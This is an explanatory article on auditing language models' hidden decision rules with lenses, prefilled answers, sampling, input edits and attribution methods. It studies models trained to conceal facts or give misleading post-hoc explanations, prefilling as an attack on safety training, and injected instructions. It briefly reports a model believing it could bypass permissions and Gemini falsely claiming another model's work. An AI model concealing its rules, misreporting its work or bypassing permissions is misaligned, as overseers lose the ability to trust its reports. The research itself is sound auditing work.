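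The objection is weaker against a lens than against a probe. A probe can learn any direction that correlates with a property, including one that the rest of the network ignores. The logit lens uses the directions that determine the output at the last layer, and whatever lies along them stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. The Jacobian lens accounts for the typical effect of later layers, but an average over 1,000 other texts is weak evidence about one prompt.

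### Testing a reading by intervention

The best reply to the objection is to change what the lens reads and see whether the answer changes. Each word has a lens vector, its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues took the vectors for two words, measured how much of each the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts. They left the rest of the activation as it was and let the forward pass continue. In symbols, if V has the two vectors as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h contains the two amounts and the new activation is

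h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. If c was (5, 1), it becomes (1, 5).

Researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

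The swap might have worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", so that exchanging spider for ant also exchanged the answers. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

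In one of their tests, the model saw a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome was strong in the readout. Swapping the readout's contents between the happy and sad versions reversed the choice in both directions. This is good evidence that the lens picked up part of the decision process and didn't just repeat words from the prompt.

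Using the same method, Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear case of readable information that a task did not use. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the language's name appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, and when they asked for a famous author in that language (from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo). But when the task was to continue the passage, the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. So whether a word in the readout affects the output can depend on the task, even for the same passage.

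A model can also use information when no word for it appears in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

A broader test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised tasks can bypass the words that the lens reads, but they cannot predict which tasks will. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because applying a yes-or-no rule learned from 100,000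 training examples might be one of those tasks.

Failed swaps are also hard to interpret. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in simple questions such as "the capital of France is", and only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Failures were concentrated where the original word was weak in the readout. The model may not have used that word, or it may have stored the concept in a direction that didn't match the word's lens vector.

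The ordinary logit lens can show the right word without identifying the direction that most affects the output. On two-step questions, removing a word's Jacobian-lens vector changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing its logit-lens vector. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, and outside checks are still limited. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

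### What a lens can find

Lenses are most useful when a model has to reach a conclusion it doesn't write down before it can answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed Opus 4.5's intermediate results in the right order. 21 reached the top of the ranking around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49, the answer, only at the end. A lens can also show a word that the model is going to use later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which ended with that word. This also makes lenses a natural tool to try on a model trained to conceal a word.

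The logit lens can show a concept as a single entry only if the concept's name fits in one token. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, appears as two entries, and the reader has to realise that they belong together. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If "income", "debt" and "high" appeared for a loan application, the auditor could not tell whether the income or the debt was high.

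Even a correct reading doesn't show which parts of the prompt the answer depends on. The swap shows that "spider" affected the model's answer about the number of legs, but not that the phrase "spins webs" led the model to "spider". To test that, the auditor could change the phrase and read the lens again, or take the gradient of the lens's score for "spider" with respect to the prompt's embeddings.

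## What does a prefilled answer reveal?

A prefill such as "yes, because" gets the model to write out a reason, whereas the logit lens gives only a list of words.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If x is the prompt, o the opening of a reply and c the rest, then

P(o, c | x) = P(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

In ordinary sampling, the chance that a reply states a particular fact by a given route depends on how likely the model is to produce the opening and how likely it is to state the fact after that opening. A prefill supplies the opening, so only the second probability matters. Suppose a model has been trained to conceal a fact, and the opening that leads to it now has a probability of only 0.001, but the model would still state the fact 60% of the time after that opening. Ordinary sampling would produce the fact by this route in about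 6 of 10,000 replies, while prefilling the opening would produce it in about 6,000.

A prefilled answer can be true even if the model would not have volunteered it, because training a model to withhold information may mainly affect how its answers begin. Past attacks on safety training fit this idea. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) traces prefilling as an attack to 2023 and cites later work that found both commercial and open models widely vulnerable to it. A prefilled answer can also be true because the model has learned to describe its own rule, either from examples of explanations or as a side effect of learning the rule.

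But the second factor measures only how probable the continuation is, and a plausible reason is probable whether or not it is the real one. People often recommend cars for their price, so "the price is reasonable" is a likely continuation of "yes, because" even if the model's decision doesn't depend on the price.

### What the car models write after "because"

Zhong and colleagues prefilled each planted model's own answer followed by "because", then let the model write up to ten more tokens, always taking the most probable one. For the BMW, the model that approves used cars wrote nothing. Its training examples contained only the answer, so it presumably learned to stop there. Other models trained without explanations also tended to stop or make something up. An empty continuation therefore doesn't show that a model has no rule, since the used-car model had learned its rule well.

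Models trained with explanations did continue the prefilled answer. In another scenario, the model decides whether a request violates a safety policy, and the rule depends on whether logging is on. A model trained on faithful explanations might continue "yes, because" with "logging = Off", while one trained on misleading explanations might cite the user's access to tools in the same confident tone. Whether the explanation is true depends on how the model was trained, which an auditor of an ordinary model usually doesn't know. Faithful explanations helped an automated auditor predict further decisions, while misleading ones made its predictions slightly worse.

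An auditor can catch some false explanations by collecting explanations for many prompts and checking whether the stated reasons predict the answers. Zhong and colleagues created misleading explanations by drawing a second decision tree from fields outside the real rule. The answer came from the real tree and the reason from the second one, so the same reason should sometimes accompany a yes and sometimes a no. The check would miss a false reason that correlates with the real one, such as a low price in a model that approves used cars. To catch that, the auditor would have to change only the price and see whether the answer changes.

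### Reasons written after the answer

When an auditor prefills "yes, because", the model writes its reason after the answer, so the reason can't have influenced the answer. It is literally a post-hoc rationalisation, although it may still be accurate. Attention lets each new token draw on the vectors at earlier positions, including the one where the model worked out its answer, so information about the real cause may be available. But the model may not use that information, and can instead infer a reason from the prompt and the answer, as an outside reader could.

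A simple control is to prefill the opposite answer. If the model continues "no, because" with an equally specific reason for rejecting the BMW, the reason it gave for approving the car is weak evidence of what its decision depended on.

Wang and colleagues ran something close to this control on a large scale, though to study a different question. They asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and prefilled the first 15 to 30 words of an answer in favour of the option that the model normally rejects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mostly went along with the opening. In one example, the prefill praised a weekend in the city, although the model normally preferred the countryside. The model continued with the bustle of city life and the chance of finding a hidden jazz club, then praised the countryside too, and finally returned to its usual choice. Since the model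 didn't choose the city, the jazz club can't have been a reason for choosing it. However, these openings already contained part of an argument, and a bare "because" gives the model less to build on.

Zhong and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) as evidence that a model may describe one computation while performing another. The loan decisions that changed with an applicant's religion, usually without any mention of religion, are a more recent example. The reasoning in those studies came before the answer and could have affected it, but a reason given after a prefilled answer can't have affected that answer.

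### Describing a rule learned from examples

Models may still be able to describe their rules. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of, for instance, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says these models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. But an auditor examining a loan or purchase decision needs to know much more than a broad trait such as a taste for risk.

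Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report how much weight they gave to each feature of a choice. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ω_i between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

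score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅

Here a_i is the option's normalised value on attribute i. Suppose only two attributes mattered, floor area with a weight of 60 and ceiling height with a weight of −40. A condo with values of 1 and 0.5 would score 60 − 20 = 40 and beat one with values of 0.4 and 0, which would score 24. Since the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one.

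They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights never appeared in the training data. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

Plunkett and colleagues gave the models further choices in separate conversations and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models didn't state a decision, so they couldn't infer their weights from it. This makes the test cleaner than a prefilled "yes, because", where the answer is already in the context. The table compares the reported weights with those estimated from the choices.

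| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

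The first row is the control. The original models guessed the weights from general knowledge, and their guesses were almost useless. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something about the weights that they could report, although nobody had told them what the weights were.

For the third row, the models received examples of correct reports for half of the decision-makers and were tested on the other half. In the last two rows, the models had no special training on the decisions and had to guess, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Better reports in these two rows suggest that the training taught the models more than the planted weights. But a model could use the same common sense to choose the cereal and to guess the weights, so these rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the second and third.

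A correlation of 0.54 is impressive for a skill that nobody trained, but it isn't good enough for an audit. If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, the model would get the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At 0.74 this rises to about 77%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people is about 0.80, so a trained model may describe its weights nearly as well as a person can, though people are not especially reliable at this either.

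The experiment also doesn't show how the models produce accurate reports, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open. The models may inspect their own processing, or fine-tuning on the choices may have also created a tendency to describe them in a matching way. An auditor can use an accurate report in either case, but the second explanation gives less reason to expect accuracy elsewhere, because the model's choices and its descriptions of them might change independently. In the extreme case of the misleading car models, training taught the decision and the description separately, and the two had nothing in common.

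Earlier, Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer and then reporting some property of it, which would not show why it gave that answer. These predictions also save an auditor little work, since running the model on the prompt gives the answer directly.

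### Recognising inserted text

If we read a prefilled answer as the model's own account, we assume that the model treats the prefilled opening as its own. Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell inserted or edited text from its own output, and they measured both detection and resistance. A model detects a prefill if, when asked afterwards, it identifies the text as not its own. It resists a prefill if its continuation abandons the inserted position, whether or not it identifies the text.

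They used harmless preferences because a model that refuses to continue a plan to seize power may simply be rejecting the plan. From 1,527 questions, they kept those on which a model made the same choice in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for or against that choice, either as a passage of reasoning, as the start of the answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without any reasoning. A model that always answers "not me" would catch every insertion, so they scored detection by balanced accuracy:

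½ × [P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 identified 34% of the reasoning passages, 35% of the answer openings and 9% of the earlier replies as inserted. It never labeled text it had written as inserted, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%, where chance is 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified far more of the inserted text, including 66% of the answer openings. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, identified almost none.

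These rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. With the most effective wording tested, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the inserted reasoning passages. This may be largely because a visible tag marked the text as thinking, which the model rarely produces for casual questions. For answer openings, it most often cited a mismatch with its usual style. Such explanations are self-reports, but other experiments support this one. Opus 4.5's odds of detecting inserted text rose almost fivefold when another model had rephrased it. When the inserted text imitated examples of the model's own replies, detection of answer openings fell from 35% to zero.

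Wang and colleagues also tested the models on longer transcripts of ordinary chats, software repairs and other tasks in which the model uses tools. Each model had to say whether it had written the assistant's side. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across four wordings of the question.

| Model | Software repair | Chat | Other tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.2–80.0% | 50.5–55.2% | 49.8–73.2% |
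| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7–86.3% | 49.3–58.7% | 45.7–74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0–81.3% | 41.7–54.5% | 49.4–66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0–58.2% | 53.5–74.0% | 49.9–77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.0–52.0% | 44.2–60.6% | 49.7–52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2–56.9% | 49.5–51.2% | 47.1–52.6% |

No model did well on all three kinds of transcript, and the wording often mattered more than the model. Some of the success came from accidental clues. The testing software had attached hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of tampering. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process.

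Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on identical text by replacing single replies in fixed conversations and asking each model how likely it was that a given reply had been replaced. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a replaced reply gets a higher rating than an original one, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.34. But when the models were asked to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of the continuations from any model mentioned tampering. So if a continuation doesn't mention tampering, an auditor can't conclude that the model accepted the text as its own.

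Detecting an inserted opening doesn't necessarily stop a model from continuing it. In 28% of the trials where the opening took an opposing position, Opus 4.5 argued for that position and afterwards identified the opening as foreign. Such a continuation is better read as the completion of someone else's text than as an admission of the model's own view. Resistance can be more informative, because a model that abandons the auditor's opening shows what it would otherwise have answered. But a model can resist inserted text without detecting it. When the questions concerned ethics or power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy in detecting it fell from 67% to 53%.

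For a purchase decision, these results support using a short opening that begins with the answer the model actually gave, as in the car experiments. Two or three words contain few stylistic clues that someone else wrote them, and the model doesn't have to reverse its position. This is an inference from longer openings, since Wang and colleagues didn't test a bare "yes, because". It also concerns only whether the model recognises the opening as foreign, and a model that takes the opening for its own can still make up the reason.

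### Which interfaces accept a prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, because they control the whole text it receives. Users of a commercial service can do so only if its interface allows it. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, by sending replies that broke off in mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I". To pass, the model had to complete the sentence in all three trials without starting afresh or repeating the opening, and only 23 combinations did.

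All eight models in their main experiment passed this test. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-coder, and DeepSeek V3. Wang and colleagues used the Claude models through Anthropic's interface and the others through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. Support for prefilling can differ between versions and providers, so an auditor should repeat the test on the service under study. Otherwise, if the interface accepts the request but starts a new reply, the auditor could mistake ordinary answers for prefilled ones.

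A service that doesn't allow prefilling may still accept a conversation containing a finished assistant reply. The auditor can insert "yes" as an earlier reply and ask for the reason in the next message. Wang and colleagues used finished replies like this to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the model then starts a new turn, so any training in how to begin an answer or a refusal applies again.

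### Writing the user's turn

In user-persona sampling, the model writes what the user might say next. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but the auditor ends it with the marker that opens the user's turn.

The argument for having the model write the user's turn resembles the argument for prefilling. Chat training usually focuses on the assistant's replies, so a habit of refusing or concealing may be tied to the assistant role, while the knowledge is available in both roles. Suppose a model has learned to assume that its users are doctors and to deny this when asked. It might mention a shift at the hospital when writing as the user.

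The method is less suitable for explaining why a model approved a car, because a typical user might respond to the approval by thanking the assistant or asking about the mileage, and wouldn't know the model's rule. A detail that seems revealing, such as the user being a doctor, may also be ordinary invention, since some real users are doctors. The auditor can check this by sampling many user turns from the model and from the version before fine-tuning, then comparing how often the detail appears. Sampling user turns requires control over the turn markers, which open-weight models allow but ordinary chat interfaces usually don't, because they add the assistant's marker automatically.

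## How much can sampling alone show?

Any service that accepts a prompt allows ordinary sampling, even if it rejects prefilled answers and controls the turn markers. People use "sampling" for three procedures with different uses. Collecting one answer to each of many inputs can suggest what rule the model follows. Drawing many answers to one input shows how likely the model is to give each answer. Changing part of that input and sampling again shows whether the answer depends on the changed part.

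### Many inputs, one answer each

Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits of information, so they can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. If there are more than 1,024 possible rules, some of them must predict the same pattern.

Suppose that each of ten fields has two possible values, and that the auditor knows how many fields the rule uses but not which ones. For a two-field rule there are 45 pairs of fields, and each pair allows ten rules that depend on both, such as "used and white" or "used or white". That makes 450 rules. The number grows very quickly with the number of fields:

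| Fields in the rule | Possible rules | Bits needed to identify one | Average rules per pattern of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 450 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 26,160 | 14.7 | 26 |
| 4 | 13,564,740 | 23.7 | 13,247 |

Ten answers to random inputs will usually identify a one-field rule, but thousands of four-field rules will still fit them. This is close to the best case. An answer gives a full bit of information only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, so an answer from a lender that approves 90% of applications gives about 0.47 bits. Numerical fields also add more possible rules, since "under $40,000" and "under $41,000" are different rules. With ten random examples, the automated auditor of Zhong and colleagues predicted 94% of new decisions correctly for one-field rules and 57% for four-field rules.

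Sampling shows more when the inputs are chosen carefully. If the only unknown is a price limit with 64 possible values, testing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so six tests are enough to find the limit. Ten random prices would leave about 11 of the 64 values possible on average. Zhong and colleagues used random inputs, which they note often miss the informative branches of a complicated rule.

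### One input, many answers

A model that chooses its words at random may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. If the true probability of a yes is p and the auditor draws n independent answers, the observed share of yeses has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gives a particular response 50% of the time, the share observed in 30 sampled answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 32% and 68%. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the error, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500 answers. Small samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If none of 30 answers is a refusal, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

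Some interfaces report the probability of each token, so one call gives the probability of a yes. When the temperature is set to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so 30 answers carry no more information than one.

Even a precise estimate of the approval rate doesn't show which field mattered. A rate of 70% is compatible with a decision that depends on the price, the condition or neither.

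### Editing the input and sampling again

To find out whether a field matters, the auditor has to compare two rates, and both contain noise. Let p₁ be the rate before the edit and p₂ the rate after it. The number of answers needed in each condition is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. The auditor therefore needs about 390 answers to the original prompt and 390 to the edited one. With only 30 answers to each prompt, the auditor has about a 12% chance of detecting this shift, and would have an 80% chance only if the shift from 50% were about 33 points.

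Testing ten fields, with one edit each and a shared set of answers to the original prompt, would take 390 answers for each of 11 prompts, or 4,290 in total. Running ten tests also makes false alarms more likely. If no field mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one field appeared to matter. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per test would reduce that chance to about 5%, but would take about 660 answers per prompt.

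All of these answers concern a single prompt. An auditor who wants the average effect of religion on loan decisions should edit many different applications once each instead of editing one application hundreds of times.

### Removing fields one at a time and together

The simplest systematic use of edits is leave-one-out, which removes each field in turn. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, define the score of part i as

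score(i) = S(x) − S(x without i)

where S measures how strongly the model favours its original output, for example by the output's log probability. Ten fields need 11 calls, including one for the original prompt.

Leave-one-out misses redundant inputs. If a model accepts any car that is used or cheap, removing either fact about a used, cheap car doesn't change the decision. Such redundancy is common in ordinary language. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" changes little because "patient" suggests a doctor, and vice versa, so leave-one-out would rank "his" as the most important word. The paper's method searches for a set of words whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original output, using gradients to choose where to start.

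Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much redundancy matters in long documents such as financial reports, which often state a figure in both a chart and the text. Of 154 sampled questions about such documents, 19.5% depended on a fact that also appeared outside its listed source. The researchers then gave four models pages that contained a fact at least twice. When they hid only the listed source, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they hid every copy they had found. For 41–56% of the correct answers, hiding only the listed source would not have shown that the answer depended on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, which the researchers chose because the facts had copies.

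Hiding every copy of a fact doesn't show which copy the model used. If two passages state the same figure and the answer changes only when we hide both, the model may have used either or both.

Shapley values account for redundancy by averaging each field's effect on the output over every order in which the fields could be added to an empty prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies this method to documents supplied to a language model. For "used or cheap", whichever of the two fields is added first changes the answer to yes and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. Ten fields have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 subsets, so the exact calculation takes 1,024 calls, one for each subset.

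Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a regression to avoid running every subset. They divide the text supplied to a model into parts, usually sentences, and delete random sets of them, keeping each part with a probability of one half. Let v_i be 1 if part i stays and 0 if it goes, and let p(v) be the probability that the model would still write its original response. They fit the equation

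log[p(v) / (1 − p(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

and use the weight w_i as the score of part i. Their fitting method, LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero, which works well when only a few sentences matter. In one example they needed 32 deletions for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. They also hid malicious instructions in the text, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

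ContextCite has less of an advantage with ten fields. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest five to ten calls per part for their own regression method, while LIME, an older one, makes thousands by default. If the interface returns only text, the auditor also has to estimate each probability from repeated answers:

| Method, for ten fields | Prompts to run | Calls with 30 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
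| Leave-one-out | 11 | 330 |
| ContextCite with 32 deletions | 32 | 960 |
| Regression with 5–10 prompts per field | 50–100 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 30,720 |

Shapley values, like integrated gradients, are the same for the rules "used or cheap" and "used and cheap". So are the weights from a linear regression on many random deletions. An auditor should keep the results of the individual runs, because those do differ between the two rules.

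Redundancy also lowers each passage's score. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, a passage whose fact was repeated elsewhere received about a third of the score of a passage whose fact appeared only once. Together, all the passages repeating a fact received about as much as one passage with an unrepeated fact. An auditor who read only the top of the ranking could therefore overlook a fact that decided the answer.

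### Edits that change too much

Unnatural inputs are a particular problem with deletions, because the model may react to the strange format rather than to the missing information. ContextCite's random deletions remove half of the text on average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit how many parts they delete at once, to stay close to the original prompt. But if the limit is two, a fact that appears in three places will survive every deletion.

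An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. Replacing a man's name with a woman's may change the applicant's apparent age, class or nationality. Using many pairs of names helps, because the unintended differences should vary from pair to pair while gender changes every time.

A placebo edit, which makes a similar change somewhere irrelevant, shows how sensitive the model is to editing in general. Yuan and colleagues covered random lines whose total area matched that of the relevant ones, and this changed 3.7–10.1% of answers. Some answers change without any edit. When Yuan and colleagues reran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on identical inputs, it switched between right and wrong on 3% of the questions whose facts appeared only once.

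### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Most tests of explanations rely on causes that researchers planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and used edits to find its causes. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), was developed at Anthropic.

They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and rated how unexpected the model's behaviour was. If a behaviour seemed unusual enough and occurred in at least 30% of the responses, Opus wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. Another model answered this question for every later response, so all the experiments on a behaviour measured the same thing.

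An investigating agent, also running on Opus 4.6, then edited the prompt, drew 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred. It usually ran 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out other explanations. It then wrote a report on what caused the behaviour, and a judge model scored how well the experiments supported the report. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

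In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite its name, max is not an upper limit. The function multiplies it by a random fraction, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said that they ran from 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
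|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining the arithmetic | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting a range had caused Gemma's error. The whole series is better evidence for this than a single edit would be, because the error became more common as the names suggested limits more strongly. But 30 responses are too few to establish the smaller differences. The fall from 87% to 73% with an added comment could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments help.

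Edits can also test causes that a ranking of tokens would not show, such as the order of the options. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that show was listed first, but in 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

### Predicting the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues judged each of the agent's written explanations by whether it helped someone predict what other edits would do. They did not assume the explanations were correct, since many were probably incomplete or partly wrong. From the experiments, they wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15.

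The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces labelling errors but doesn't eliminate them. With 30 responses per condition, a real shift from 50% to 80% would show up as 15 points or less about one time in ten. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated each edit and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that didn't reproduce. They dropped a similar share whose edits had changed several things at once, and excluded behaviours with only a vague cause. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

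A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use a tool that interprets Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into features with short descriptions. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

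| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. The results were similar with Qwen3-8B and when the filters weren't used. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients or the logit lens, so their findings don't apply directly to either.

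The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three. Its output was sometimes misleading. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of another tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude that the setting had no effect.

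Predictors that read the models' own explanations did no better than predictors that read only the conversation. Training models to write explanations like the agent's helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because these explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked better, and brought two Qwen models roughly level with Opus 4.8. But the improvement doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

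Anyone who can sample from the model can make an edit and observe its effect instead of predicting it, so the test is only a substitute for cases where no clean edit exists. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model thought it could legitimately bypass its permissions. The claim suggests that the model would have behaved differently if it had not believed this, but it is hard to write an edit that changes only that belief. Adding "you may not bypass permissions" to the prompt would also change the model's instructions. They conclude that such a claim should count only as suggestive evidence when it rests on a tool's output alone.

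## Which method recovers a known rule best?

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on ordinary models but did not include gradients or the logit lens. Pando, the benchmark that contains the BMW example, tests gradients, the logit lens, prefilled answers and plain sampling on one set of models with known rules.

### 720 models and ten examples

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, 20 for every combination of three decisions, four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation. Each model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Every prompt has five fields with two possible values each, such as new or used, and five numerical fields.

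Each rule is a decision tree whose depth is the number of fields it checks, from one to four. A tree of depth three might first check whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, then whether the estimated risk is above 70. Every path checks all of the tree's fields, so a tree of depth d has 2^d endpoints, each with a yes or a no. Zhong and colleagues chose these answers at random but kept the share of yeses between 40% and 60%. About one model in ten failed to learn its rule well enough, and the researchers retrained those models from a new random start.

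Each method was tested on 100 prompts per planted model, half with the answer yes and half with no. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received ten of these prompts, chosen at random, with the planted model's answers, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applied this rule to the other 90 prompts. Accuracy is the share of those 90 predictions that match the planted model's answers. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.1 received only the ten examples. In the other conditions, it also received one tool's output for the same ten prompts, such as the RelP score of every field or the words the planted model wrote after a prefilled "yes, because". The instructions were otherwise the same.

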